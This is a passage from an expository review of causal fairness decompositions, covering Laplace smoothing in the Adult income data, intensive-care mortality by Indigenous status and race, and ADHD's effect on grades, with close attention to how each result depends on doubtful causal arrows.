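FairMind uses Laplace smoothing, so an empty stratum doesn't cause an error. Before calculating any rate, the software adds one imaginary person to each possible outcome. An empty stratum then contains one imaginary person with a low income and one with a high income, so the estimated chance of each is 50%. For female husbands, the estimated chance of a low income is therefore close to one half, regardless of labour market conditions.

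This invented value has a large influence because 40% of all records are husbands. Replacing it with 0% or 100% moves the total effect by about 20 points in either direction. Doing the same for male wives adds a little over 2 points each way. With the counts from the standard version of the data, the reported effect of 0.53 points could therefore be anything from about −22 to +23 points, depending on values that are not in the data.

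The observed gap is about 19 points in the first analysis and 17.36 in the second. It should be the same in both, because it compares only the incomes of women and men and does not depend on which other variables are in the model. The difference probably comes from smoothing, which pulls the rates in small cells towards one half. The second model divides people into far more cells, by country, hours, occupation and relationship status. A different treatment of missing values could also contribute. The difference between the two gaps is about three times as large as the total effect that the second analysis reports.

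Merging husbands and wives into one category of married people would remove most of the empty cells, but it would not repair the analysis. Marital status would still come after sex in the causal order, and the file contains far fewer married women than married men. Of the 22,379 people in Sharma's count who are married to a civilian spouse, 88.9% are men, which gives roughly 19,900 men and 2,500 women. In the population, the numbers must have been nearly equal. Any comparison between them in this file would therefore set a small, selected group of women against a much larger group of men.

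The second finding depends almost entirely on the direction of the arrow between relationship status and sex. Berarducci and colleagues attribute 16.85 points to confounding by relationship status and −0.02 to native country. If the arrow were reversed, the 16.85 points would count as part of the effect of sex.

### A small total effect with opposed parts

The second analysis also splits the total effect of 0.53 points. The direct effect is −0.51 points, so women would be slightly less likely than men to have a low income if they kept the hours and occupations they would have had as men. The change in hours and occupation contributes +1.04 points, of which 0.27 comes through hours and 0.77 through occupation. The table in the paper gives the indirect effect as −1.04 because it refers to the opposite change, from female to male. Subtracting it from the direct effect gives the total:

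−0.51 − (−1.04) = 0.53

An analyst who saw only the total effect might conclude that neither path has an effect. But the estimates for the separate paths are no more trustworthy here than the total, because they rely on the same empty cells and Berarducci and colleagues give no confidence intervals. In a dataset of this size, even the unadjusted difference between men and women has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and adjustment normally increases it.

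Averaging over several groups can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. For race, Berarducci and colleagues compare three groups with two others, which gives six total effects on income. The effects range from −12.6 to +9.5 points but average only 0.6 points. Berarducci and colleagues warn about such cancellations and recommend looking at the individual pairs.

### Race and survival in intensive care

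Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, offer better evidence of opposing effects. They studied hospital deaths among intensive care patients in Australia and the United States. The Australian data cover 181 hospitals between 2018 and 2024, and the US data come from one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The protected attribute is Indigenous status in the Australian data and race (African-American or white) in the US data.

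The confounders are age, sex and, in Australia only, the socioeconomic status of the patient's postcode. The mediators are chronic health or predicted risk of death, the diagnosis, the severity of the illness, and whether the admission was planned. In the table, a positive number means that minority patients die more often, which reverses the signs in the paper:

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
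| All patients | 1,035,890 | 38,844 |
| Minority patients | 38,736 | 4,640 |
| Observed gap | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Confounded part | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Indirect effect | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total effect (indirect plus direct) | +2.2 | +0.3 |

The observed gaps have opposite signs in the two countries, but each of the three components has the same sign in both. Minority patients are younger, which lowers their risk of dying, but they arrive sicker and more often as emergencies, which raises it. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, minority patients survive slightly more often. In the US data, the total effect is 0.3 points because the indirect and direct effects, each at least three times as large, partly cancel out.

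Plečko and colleagues used doubly robust estimators and averaged the direct and indirect effects over minority patients instead of all patients. They report that all the components were statistically significant. The US mortality gap is less certain than the p-value below 0.001 in their table of patient characteristics would indicate. With 318 deaths among 4,640 African-American patients and 2,627 among 34,204 white patients, the p-value is about 0.04, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −1.6 to 0.0 percentage points.

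They also checked for overlap between the groups. For every patient, they estimated the probability of belonging to each group, given the confounders and mediators, and took the smaller of the two. They then removed the 1% of patients with the smallest values, repeated the analysis, and continued up to 5%. The components did not change significantly, and they detected no significant violation of positivity in the trimmed data with a separate test.

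Averaging over minority patients makes the positivity condition easier to meet because, as Liu and colleagues explain, an average over one group requires only one side of the condition. Each Indigenous patient needs comparable non-Indigenous patients, and non-Indigenous patients make up over 96% of the Australian data. It doesn't matter if some wealthy 85-year-olds have no Indigenous counterpart.

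The results also barely changed when Plečko and colleagues accounted for another 58,788 Australian patients with no recorded Indigenous status. They predicted the missing status from the other variables ten times, assuming that whether a hospital recorded it did not depend on the status itself once the other variables were known.

The total effect depends most on the arrow between race and age at admission. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other patients. The analysis treats this difference as confounding, but the paper suggests that it is probably due to chronic illness and poor access to primary care. If being Indigenous leads people to fall seriously ill earlier, age at admission is a consequence of the attribute, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. If all the confounded variation were causal, the total effect among the Australian patients would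 be the observed 0.4 points instead of 2.2. The true effect may lie between these values, because some of the age difference could come from the Indigenous population being younger.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, argues that Indigenous status and the sociodemographic variables, including postcode, share historical causes and that neither causes the other. The second claim is doubtful for an adult's postcode, since discrimination in jobs and housing can affect where someone lives.

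The direct effect has a different weakness, which is that the data contain only people who were admitted to intensive care. Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains the better survival of minority patients, because they found it in two populations with distant ancestries and mainly in medical rather than surgical admissions. They propose that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with conditions that a family doctor could have treated earlier. Minority patients would then be less ill on average than they appear from their records. In the graph, selecting on admission means conditioning on a collider between race and the true severity of the illness.

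They tested this explanation with population figures. Indigenous Australians were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 1.8 times as likely for emergency surgery, but 14% less likely for planned surgery. Across twelve combinations of age group and type of admission, the survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger (correlation 0.45, 95% interval 0.22 to 0.68). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely to return to intensive care. The pattern supports the explanation, but a correlation across twelve groups does not rule out others, such as differences in how common each disease is. In any case, the estimate of −0.5 points is poor evidence that hospitals treat Indigenous patients better.

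Plečko's later study followed 249,958 of the Australian admissions from 2023 and 2024 for up to 180 days. The difference in survival was no longer distinguishable from zero after day 80, but its components still had opposite signs. Worse health on arrival lowered the survival of Indigenous patients by almost 3 points at day 50 and by more later, while their younger age and the direct effect raised it. The study uses the same database and the same kind of graph as the first, so it isn't an independent test of the graph. Plečko names two possible hidden confounders, genetic variation and living in a remote area. Remoteness seems particularly important, because it could affect both how ill patients are on arrival and how they fare after they leave.

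### A result that survives a doubtful arrow

Ai's study of ADHD is less sensitive to its most doubtful arrow. The estimated total effect on science and mathematics grades is −0.526 standard deviations, of which −0.424 is direct and −0.102 comes through the courses students took and their science club membership. A separate machine-learning method estimated the total effect at −0.530, with a 95% interval from −0.59 to −0.47.

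This agreement shows that the result does not depend on the choice of estimator. Removing the students with the most extreme propensity scores, up to 5% of the sample, changed each component by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a lack of overlap is also unlikely to explain the result. Both checks assume that the list of confounders is correct.

The doubtful arrow is the one between ADHD and educational expectations in ninth grade, which may be a mediator rather than a confounder. Of the students with a diagnosis, 17.6% expected to finish their education with a high-school diploma, compared with 9.8% of the others. If the arrow runs from ADHD to expectations, some of the −0.144 that Ai attributes to confounding is probably part of the total effect, which would then be closer to the observed gap of −0.67. The effect would still be negative and of similar size, whereas reversing one arrow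 in the Adult data changes the effect from half a point to about 17 points.

The direct effect depends more than the total effect on which mediators are measured. Ai's mediators cover three mathematics courses and a science club, but not teachers' expectations, special education or stigma, which Ai mentions as possible explanations. If the data included these, some of the 0.424 would move from the direct effect to the indirect effect, and the total would stay the same.
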